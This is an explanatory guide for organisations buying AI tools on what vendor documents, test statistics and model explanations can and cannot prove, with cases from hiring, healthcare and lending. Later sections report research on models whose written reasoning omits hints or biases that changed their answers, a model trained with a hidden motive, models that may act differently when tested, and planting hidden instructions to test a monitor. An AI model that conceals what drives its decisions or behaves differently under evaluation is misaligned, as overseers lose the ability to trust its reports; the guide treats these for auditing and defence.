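The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI reports the new, lower figure as a decline in transparency, but several changes since 2024 weaken the comparison. Wan and colleagues replaced or changed most of the questions and made several of them stricter. Nine questions stayed the same and 55 were new. They also added new companies, and only half as many companies prepared reports as in 2024. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its computing power and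 energy use in 2024 and no longer does.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, who uses their models and what effects the models have. A careful deployer would care most about the training data and how far it overlaps with the test questions. No company adequately disclosed that overlap, so a buyer cannot tell how many of the test answers were in the training data.

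The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) were considerably more open than the rest, possibly because business customers ask harder questions than consumers do. Four companies are too few to establish this, and one developer refused to take part, saying that this sort of transparency is not appropriate for companies that serve businesses.

The researchers awarded points for disclosure, so a high score does not mean that the published information is accurate. A vendor with a low score may tell its customers more in private than it publishes.

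### Who receives what under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory, but different readers receive different documents. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) traced who receives which documents for a tool that ranks job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk. They worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In their example, a bank builds the tool on another company's foundation model, and the bank's human resources department uses it.

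| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Foundation model developer | EU AI Office and national regulators, on request | Design choices, training methods, data and computing power; test results for the most powerful models |
| Information for application developers (Annex XII) | Foundation model developer | Companies that build on the model | Intended tasks, permitted uses, technical requirements, and the type and origin of training data |
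| Summary of training content | Foundation model developer | The public | Main sources of training data |
| Instructions for use | Provider of the high-risk system | Deployer | Purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight |

Article 53 of the Act requires the foundation model developer to write three documents. The largest loss of information comes at this first step. Regulators can obtain the developer's reasons for its main design choices, but the company that builds the hiring tool receives only a high-level description. Annex XII, which lists what that company must receive, does not include test results. The developer must give application developers a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do, but it may protect its trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models need not write the documents for regulators or application developers unless the model is powerful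 enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The EU's Code of Practice for these developers, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, provides a Model Documentation Form that marks which items are for regulators and which are for application developers. The form has fields for a model's intended purpose, known limitations and technical requirements, but Punzi and colleagues think it leaves the gap largely unchanged because it follows the division between the two annexes. Developers that sign the Code also promise to answer application developers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. This may be more useful to the hiring-tool company than the form, because the company can ask about its own use. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way.

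Deployers can also read the public summary of training content. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, calls it authors' only routine way to learn whether a developer respected their wishes, since they cannot inspect the data. Kochetkov also criticises the duty to publish it for serving regulators more than the people who would act on the information. Deployers have a similar problem, because a list of the main sources will not show whether the data included a particular hospital's records.

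More information can be lost between the hiring-tool company and the employer. Suppose the foundation model learned mostly from English text, with some Italian and very little Romanian. The developer does not have to give the hiring-tool company a breakdown by language. The company tests its tool on English and Italian CVs and puts both accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The employer then receives 50 CVs in Romanian. Its documents contain no false statements, but they don't show whether the tool can rank these applicants fairly.

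The company can fill some gaps by testing. Punzi and colleagues suggest, among other evidence, a report on how removing a detail from a CV changes the applicant's score. If removing the address lowers the score sharply, the employer needs to know. If the model is open, the company can also examine its internal workings, although Punzi and colleagues point out that open models are hard to understand too.

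The applicant, at the end of this chain, may ask for the most information. Under Article 86, an applicant significantly affected by the tool's output can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The employer, which knows the least about the model, must provide that explanation.

Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements for high-risk hiring tools into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, many of which a company could not answer fully without the foundation model developer's help. They analysed the law using a hypothetical tool and did not measure how often developers refuse to help, so they identify gaps that the rules permit, many of which a cooperative developer could close. The Act expects the company and the developer to settle the details in a written agreement, and the AI Office may recommend standard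 terms. According to Punzi and colleagues, the Office has not yet published any.

The duties also start at different times. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the rules on high-risk systems, including the duty to supply instructions for use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools. An employer should therefore check the amended timetable before assuming that its vendor already has a legal duty to supply instructions. The Act gives buyers no right to instructions for tools that are not high-risk, which may include a clinic's transcription-only scribe.

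### A label for American health software

The United States tried a more direct approach in healthcare by requiring vendors to show the information to the product's users. A 2024 federal rule covered predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, in certified health-record software. Most large vendors seek certification because hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule defined predictive tools broadly, as any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision.

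From January 2025, the vendor had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each such tool it supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the vendor had validated it, how well it performed, and how the vendor would maintain and monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the vendor also had to identify uses the tool was not meant for and write in plain language. This is close to what a hospital would want in its file. The requirement did not cover products a hospital bought separately, and for some items, such as validation by outsiders, a vendor could comply by stating that the information was not available.

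How fully vendors completed these labels matters as much as the length of the list. In 2022, before the rule, Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared the documentation for 12 prediction models from Epic, a large health-records company, with published reporting guidelines. The documents often lacked information that a hospital would need to judge whether a model was reliable and fair. The rule should have improved this, but a vendor that had never tested its tool on patients like a hospital's own could still fill in the label honestly and give the hospital little useful information.

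The requirement will end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) proposed removing it in December 2025, along with 34 of the 60 criteria for certification. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes a narrower final rule, issued in October 2026, which removes only 14 criteria. The rule still removes the labels and, on the same date, a related duty to manage the tools' risks.

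According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the medical-device regulator and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the labels, and some argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose products and oversee safety. Their argument is stronger, because a doctor on a night shift has no time to read about validation data, so how often doctors open a label shows little about its value to the tool's buyers. The agency's point about other regulation is also weaker than it sounds, because many of these tools fall outside the medical-device rules.

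The discrimination rule requires hospitals to look for tools that use race, sex or age as inputs. The labels' source attributes included this information, so many hospitals will find the search harder once the labels disappear. A hospital will then have to ask each vendor directly. If a vendor doesn't answer, that might count in the hospital's favour under the rule, at least if the hospital can show that it asked.

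### What a file of documents proves

Suppose the housing association's tool summarises a letter about a carbon monoxide alarm as a request for new batteries, and the tenant falls ill. The association's file contains the system card, the application developer's product guide and an email in which the developer named the model and described its usual errors. These documents show that the association asked sensible questions before it bought the tool, and they record what answers it received and when. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did less than this.

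The file does not show that the answers were true, let alone true of tenants' letters. A court applying the UK test for reliance on a supplier's information would look for steps to verify it, and saving a document does not verify what it says. The association's position would be much stronger if an employee had compared the tool's summaries with 200 real letters and kept the results.

A customer can accept some of a vendor's statements without checking them. If the vendor's terms forbid medical use, the customer can rely on the document because the vendor makes that rule. A release date or version number is also reasonably safe to accept, since the vendor knows it and has little reason to misstate it. Accuracy claims need checking because accuracy depends on the customer as well as the model. A vendor can honestly report 97% accuracy, and the figure can still be wrong for a housing association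 whose tenants write by hand, in several languages, about old boilers.

The case of Australian Clinical Labs suggests that reading the documents also creates obligations. If the product guide warns that the tool sometimes misses safety hazards, the association would need to show how it responded, for example by having someone read every letter that mentions gas, smoke or an alarm.

The association should record any question the developer refused to answer. Because vendors revise their web pages, it should also save a dated copy of every document and note which version of the tool each one describes. Otherwise it may defend itself with a card for a model that had not been used to read its tenants' letters for months before the accident.

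## What test results can prove

A test can show how often an AI tool fails on cases like those in the test, but not whether it got a particular case right, which is what most lawsuits are about. If the housing association's tool mistakes a letter about a carbon monoxide alarm for a request for batteries, a good test result can still help the association show that it had reason to trust the tool and knew roughly how many mistakes its staff would have to catch.

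### Who runs the test

Before release, a foundation model developer mostly tests general abilities, such as answering exam questions. It uses public or specially written questions, and the version it tests may differ slightly from the one customers get. An application developer can test the whole product before launch, but it chooses the test data. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a project, run from Singapore, that matched 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It notes that much current testing concerns the safety of foundation models, although a finished application can fail in more places because it connects the model to a company's own data and systems. For example, the association's tool might miss a gas leak because a scanner cut off the last line of the letter, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

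A deployer can test the finished product by using it as any customer would. This measures how well the version running that day handles the deployer's own cases, provided someone knows the right answers to them. According to the FTC, Rite Aid skipped this kind of testing. Court and colleagues describe how people testing the US emergency call centre's translation tool brought phrases from real text messages to see how it handled typing errors, idioms and mixed languages. Software updates had prevented any testing on an earlier visit.

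Monitoring after launch measures the mistakes made on real people's data by whichever version is running, and that version may change halfway through the month. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that tests before launch are not enough because they mostly take place in controlled settings and a model can respond differently to the same input. But monitoring counts only the mistakes that someone notices. If the association receives no complaints about its summaries, that may be because nobody has compared them with the letters.

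Checking a random sample avoids much of this problem. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors audited a random sample of their own notes and found occasional inventions and omissions. The researchers relied on such checks partly because the scribe's proprietary design made independent validation difficult. A doctor who overlooked an omission when signing a note may overlook it again, so a colleague should check the notes instead.

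### The rule of three

Suppose the association picks 300 letters at random, compares each summary with the original and finds no serious mistakes. The tool may still make some. Let p be the share of all letters on which it makes a serious mistake. The chance that it handles one letter correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles all n letters in a test correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

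(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p. For 300 letters, this bound is 3/300, or 1%.

A clean test makes failure rates above 1% hard to believe, but that bound is not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be just below 1%, one letter in 10,000, or zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. At a rate just below 1%, the association could therefore face about 1,000 serious mistakes over 100,000 letters, even after a clean test.

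Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the summaries. If an employee reads every original that mentions gas, smoke or an alarm, most of the dangerous mistakes should do no harm. If the tool sends its summaries straight to a contractor, the same test result supports a much weaker defence.

The bound is looser for any smaller group. If 60 of the 300 letters came from tenants who write in Polish, the bound for those tenants is 3/60, or 5%, even though the tool made no mistakes on their letters. The association would need 300 Polish letters to bring it down to 1%. An employer testing whether a hiring tool treats several groups fairly needs enough cases from each.

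Ruling out rare failures requires much larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 test cases without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes 29,956. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that existing safety tests provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

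Official guidance can understate how many prompts a test needs. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's digital regulator, says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. The correct figure is about 92,000. A test with 10,000 prompts would miss the failure more than a third of the time.

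The formula 3/n applies only to a test with no failures, but a test with one failure can still give a useful result. One failure in 300 letters raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The association should report that figure and not replace the failed letter with an easier one.

Tests are less useful for choosing between two good products. If one fails on 1% of cases and the other on 0.5%, Kaur's figures imply that a buyer needs about 3,700 cases per product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A buyer that tests each on 200 letters can reject a bad product but cannot reliably rank two good ones.

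### Tests that prove less than they seem to

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. An employee could produce 300 letters by writing 12 and making 25 versions of each with different names and addresses, but a tool that handles one version well will probably handle the others too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each letter and ρ measures how similar the results for those versions are. With 25 versions and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 letters are worth about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur calls this correction a first approximation, but similar cases always make a clean test less informative.

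Testing a language model on the same letter several times is still worthwhile, because it may summarise the letter correctly once and wrongly the next time. The repeats do not count as new letters, though, and a vendor should state whether it is counting letters or runs. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A deployer would want that number, because users receive individual responses.

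The test cases must also resemble the ones the tool will handle. As Kaur points out, a clean result on the wrong cases puts no limit on the failure rate in use. This matters for a clinic like the one in Melbourne whose patients use interpreters. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of the errors into their notes. Ten of the 20 errors were made in relaying what the patient had said, and one scribe repeated eight of those while the other repeated all ten. Twenty errors are too few to give precise rates, but a vendor that tested only consultations without an interpreter would not have found these failures.

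Test results also include only the failures that the checker recognises. If the person checking the association's summaries overlooks half of the serious mistakes, a bound of 1% on the serious mistakes they would find becomes 2% for all serious mistakes. Vendors often use another language model as the checker because it is faster. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Australia, the UK, the EU and the US. A buyer can ask whether the vendor made this comparison.

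Finally, the tester must not keep testing until the result looks good. Suppose a tool fails on 1% of letters, and after each failure its developer makes a small change that does not help and restarts the count. After about 1,900 letters, on average, the developer will have 300 clean results in a row and can report them truthfully. A deployer should therefore ask how many rounds of testing there were, and keep records of its own failed rounds.

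*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The developer can check the results as often as it likes and stop testing when they are good enough. If 300 letters revealed six kinds of mistake that appeared only once each, a standard estimate of the chance that the next letter reveals a new kind is 6/300, or 2%. The paper's bound is more complicated because it has to remain valid at every check. The method suits a developer that fixes each kind of failure as it appears, but someone still has to decide when two failures are of the same kind.

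### A sepsis model at four American health systems

In 2018 the health-records company Epic released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre in 2021, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

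Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Teams meeting as the source of those figures. The study tested the new version independently on data from 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, collected after each had switched the model on. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

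| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's AUROC figures broadly held up, and the new version performed better than the old one everywhere. But a hospital could have learned little from the AUROC alone about what the model would be like to use. In the Michigan analysis, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of those, along with roughly 163 visits without sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, largely because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

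A hospital could not safely copy another hospital's settings either. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff score of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

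The figures also depend on what counts as one result. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient may have dozens. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another study of the second version, the AUROC was 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted each prediction. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means about 24 false alerts for every true one. Both calculations are legitimate, but the second is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off an alert.

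Wong and colleagues' results may make the model look somewhat better than it is. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own past patients, so the study does not show how well it works without that adjustment. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. The study did not examine whether the model saved lives.

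Independent tests like this one are rare. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of research on medical AI, found that only 5.5% of the records in its main analysis reported testing at outside or multiple sites. A hospital with no local results should not assume somebody else has checked the product.

### When a passed test stops being useful

A model can score higher on a test if the questions were in its training data than it would on new ones, so the International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis. The housing association could more simply test a model on its tenants' letters, which have probably never been online, as long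 as the vendor does not train on them.

The product can also change after the test. A vendor might edit the tool's instructions to make the summaries shorter, and the tool might start leaving out symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning. If the association connected the tool to its repairs calendar, the tool would make as many mistakes as before, but a mistake could now cancel an engineer's visit without anyone reading the letter. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after significant changes to the model, its instructions or the systems connected to it.

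Some changes happen without the deployer's knowledge. If the application developer switches to a newer model, the association's 300 clean results describe a tool it no longer uses. Participants in the workshops for Rao and colleagues' report said that vendors' rapid releases made monitoring harder. The association can partly protect itself by setting aside 50 letters and rerunning them every month. If an update raised the rate of serious mistakes to 6%, at least one would appear in the monthly test about 95% of the time. The test would probably not detect an increase from 0.1% to 0.5%.

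*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which can invalidate the result. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as usual.

### A test plan for a GP practice

A practice like the one that recorded the false diabetes diagnosis could run a useful test in about a week, using the hospital letters it already holds.

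First, the practice manager and a doctor would write down what counts as a serious mistake, such as an invented diagnosis, a wrong drug or a missing request for urgent follow-up. They would also decide how many they would accept. IMDA warns against quietly changing this threshold later to get a passing result. They would then pick 200 recent letters at random and add more of the difficult kinds, such as faint scans and long discharge letters. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The practice would need to remove patients' names or make sure that its agreement with the vendor covers the trial.

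Someone who did not choose the product would compare each summary with its letter. Checking the 200 random letters would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. The checker would also run 20 of the letters through the product three times each to see whether the summaries change, and record the date and product version.

If the tool makes no serious mistakes on the 200 letters, the upper bound on its rate of serious mistakes is 1.5%. A practice that handles 20,000 letters a year could still receive about 300 seriously wrong summaries, so this test would not justify filing summaries unread. The practice should therefore test its reviewers too. It could put 40 summaries with deliberate mistakes into a training copy of the system and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 36, about 30 of the 300 wrong summaries might get through in a year. Reviewers who know about the exercise may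 be more careful than usual, so the real number could be higher.

After launch, a colleague could check ten randomly chosen summaries a week. A year of clean checks would lower the bound to about 0.6% if the product stayed the same, but the practice would have to start counting again after a major update.

### A test plan for a bank or hospital

Larger organisations have the resources to set a separate limit for each kind of mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes how this could work for software that reads financial documents. For each critical item, such as the income on a payslip, the organisation chooses the highest error rate it can tolerate. The software processes documents automatically only if the upper bound on the error rate for every item is below that item's limit. Otherwise, an employee checks them.

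A bank that sets the limit for income errors at 0.1% would need the software to process about 2,995 payslips without error to be 95% confident that it meets the limit. To be 95% confident about five items at once, the bank can divide the 5% chance of being wrong equally between them, which requires about 4,600 error-free cases for each. The bank should plan a larger test that allows a few errors, because software with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still make at least one mistake in 2,995 payslips about 78% of the time.

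The bank should count payslips from different employers separately, since 3,000 payslips from one payroll system test the software on only one format. It should also include old cases in which it later discovered the correct income, because an employee reading a blurred payslip can make the same mistake as the software.

A hospital testing a prediction model can run it silently first, calculating scores for current patients without showing them to staff. This prevents alerts from influencing treatment during the test, which Wong and colleagues could not do because their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts. After a few months, the hospital can set the alert threshold so that nurses can handle the number of alerts, and compare results between wards and groups of patients. It could then switch on the alerts in one ward and compare it with the others.

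Once the model is in general use, the hospital needs to monitor more than its accuracy. Rao and colleagues' categories also include how people interact with the system and whether the service is reliable. A sepsis model could stay just as accurate while nurses stop responding to its alerts, so the hospital should record how often they respond and how quickly.

Organisations that want a fuller procedure can consult NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a voluntary, four-stage draft method for designing tests around an organisation's own aims. Following it would not in itself prove that a test was good enough.

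### Where the vendor has to help

The GP practice can carry out almost all of its plan alone, but it needs the vendor to tell it which version it is using and when that version changes. A bank needs a way to submit payslips in bulk, because testing thousands by hand through the ordinary screen would take too long. It also needs the vendor to keep the tested version available until the bank has finished checking the next one. The hospital needs access to the model's scores, and perhaps help adjusting the model to its own patients.

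A deployer should also ask the vendor how many cases it ran in its own tests, how many failed, how it chose the cases and who graded them. These are basic questions, but in nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and cases. The deployer usually has to take the vendor's answers on trust, though an outside auditor might be able to check them.

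The vendor also has more information about rare failures than any single customer can collect. If a tool invents a cancer diagnosis once in 50,000 letters, a practice with 20,000 letters a year would see this about once every two and a half years, and would probably treat it as a one-off. Across 500 such practices, it would happen about 200 times a year. If the practices report their errors, the vendor can recognise the pattern and warn all of them.

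## What explanations and interpretability claims can prove

Suppose a bank uses a tool that reads loan applications and recommends approval or refusal, which a vendor built on another company's foundation model. A test can show that the tool wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, but not why it refused a particular one. Vendors may offer four kinds of explanation: scores for how much each input mattered, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, readings of the model's internal activity, and an account of the mechanism that produced the output. The bank can check some of these itself, but has to take others largely on trust.

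### Scores for each input

With each refusal, the tool might list the applicant's details and score how much each one affected the result. Software usually calculates these scores by removing or altering details and recording how the output changes.

Two sound explanation methods can produce different numbers. Suppose the tool scores an applicant 60 out of 100. Removing either the job title or the employer's name leaves the score at 60, because the other still reveals the applicant's occupation. Removing both lowers it to 40. A method that removes one detail at a time therefore gives each a value of zero. A method that uses Shapley values adds the details in every possible order and averages the changes. Whichever detail comes first adds 20 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 10. Both calculations are correct, but a bank that saw only the zeros could conclude that occupation played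 no part, so it needs to know which method the vendor used.

The bank can check the scores without access to the model's internals by editing an application, running it again and seeing whether the result changes in line with the scores. If changing a detail scored as trivial reverses the decision, the scores are misleading.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one example, they asked Google's Gemma 3 27B model to explain a short program that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The program's two settings were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30 answers. The researchers had found a cause of the error, and a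 way to prevent most of it, without looking inside the model.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates these steps as text, just as it generates the answer. They can leave out something that changed the decision, even though they can look to a bank like a loan officer's notes.

Researchers have tested for such omissions since 2023 by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one of the answers, such as a remark that the user thinks it is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

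In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The share of hints that influenced the answer and were acknowledged in the reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training and family predicted this share better than its size did.

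These percentages depend partly on how researchers count an acknowledgement. Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A vendor that tells the bank its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" should therefore explain who or what counted the acknowledgements.

The bank may also see less than the researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found words related to the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A related word is weaker evidence than an admission that the hint mattered, but the gap is large. Commercial providers generally do not expose their models' intermediate reasoning, according to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), which describes a way to extract it. The same paper found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often completed routine calculations without writing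 down every step. The written reasoning could therefore be accurate and still omit the step the bank wanted to see.

Planted hints are artificial, and few real loan applications contain one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on more realistic hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using pairs of applications that differed in one respect. It counted that difference as a hidden influence if it consistently shifted decisions but the models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different outcomes.

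In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and an acceptable weakness for the other. Two Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points. In the hiring test, five of the seven models favoured women by roughly three to five points and usually did not cite gender.

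Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, and the loan applications were synthetic, so the figures do not describe a product on sale today. But the bank can reuse the method by running 1,000 old applications twice, once with a covering letter in formal English and once with a letter stating the same facts in chatty English. Suppose 60 applicants are approved only with the formal letter and 25 only with the chatty one. If style made no difference, the 85 changed decisions should split roughly evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand such tests. Formal letters raise the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points (35 more approvals in 1,000). If style never appears in the model's stated reasoning, the bank knows that the reasoning is incomplete.

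The method can also miss biases. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, they detected 85% of the planted biases. They also point out that the method can find only influences that a person or another model suggests testing.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to work out the answer, as in a long calculation, and research in which models kept writing reasoning well after they had settled on an answer. If the reasoning gives the applicant's income as £23,000 and the payslips show £32,000, a reviewer can catch the mistake. But the bank learns very little about whether religion affected the result from reasoning that does not mention it.

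### Readings of internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a second system to interpret these numbers, and a vendor can use its readings to monitor for behaviour that the model's output does not show.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic starts with three copies of a model. It leaves the first unchanged and takes activations from it, trains the second to describe each activation in words, and trains the third to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores.

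Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the quality of the reconstruction like this:

share of variation explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Their tools scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1, so the descriptions carried a lot of information about the activations. But a description can score well even if some of its sentences are false. When the researchers gave the model the first line of a poem about someone who saw a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anyone can catch that mistake by rereading the poem, but an invented statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch,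 so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

The readings have been useful for finding leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations kept referring to the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked automated auditors to discover it. The auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool, even without access to the training data, and in less than 3% without the tool. That is an improvement, but auditors with the tool still failed more than five times out of six.

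Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such readings help to explain ordinary behaviour. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that model's behaviour. Opus 4.8 did no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including Anthropic's, than with the conversation alone. The readings usually mentioned both the changed detail and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. Readings from Anthropic's tool explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect behaviour. The bank wants to answer the same kind of question, namely whether a different income or address would have changed the decision.

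A deployer of a closed model cannot check a reading of the model against its activations, but it can test a monitor's alarms. If the vendor sells the bank a monitor that is supposed to detect hidden instructions in applications, the bank can add such instructions to 50 old applications, leave 1,000 others unchanged, and count the missed attacks and false alarms. This would show how well the monitor detects those attacks, even if the bank cannot verify its readings. Anthropic has released its code and trained tools for several open models, so a bank with enough technical skill could also check readings against activations if its product runs on one of those models.

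### An account of the mechanism

The most ambitious explanation would trace how the parts of a model combined to produce a particular refusal. Researchers build this kind of explanation by identifying parts that seem to matter and working out how they influence each other. They then alter one part and check whether the output changes as they predicted. If it does not, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

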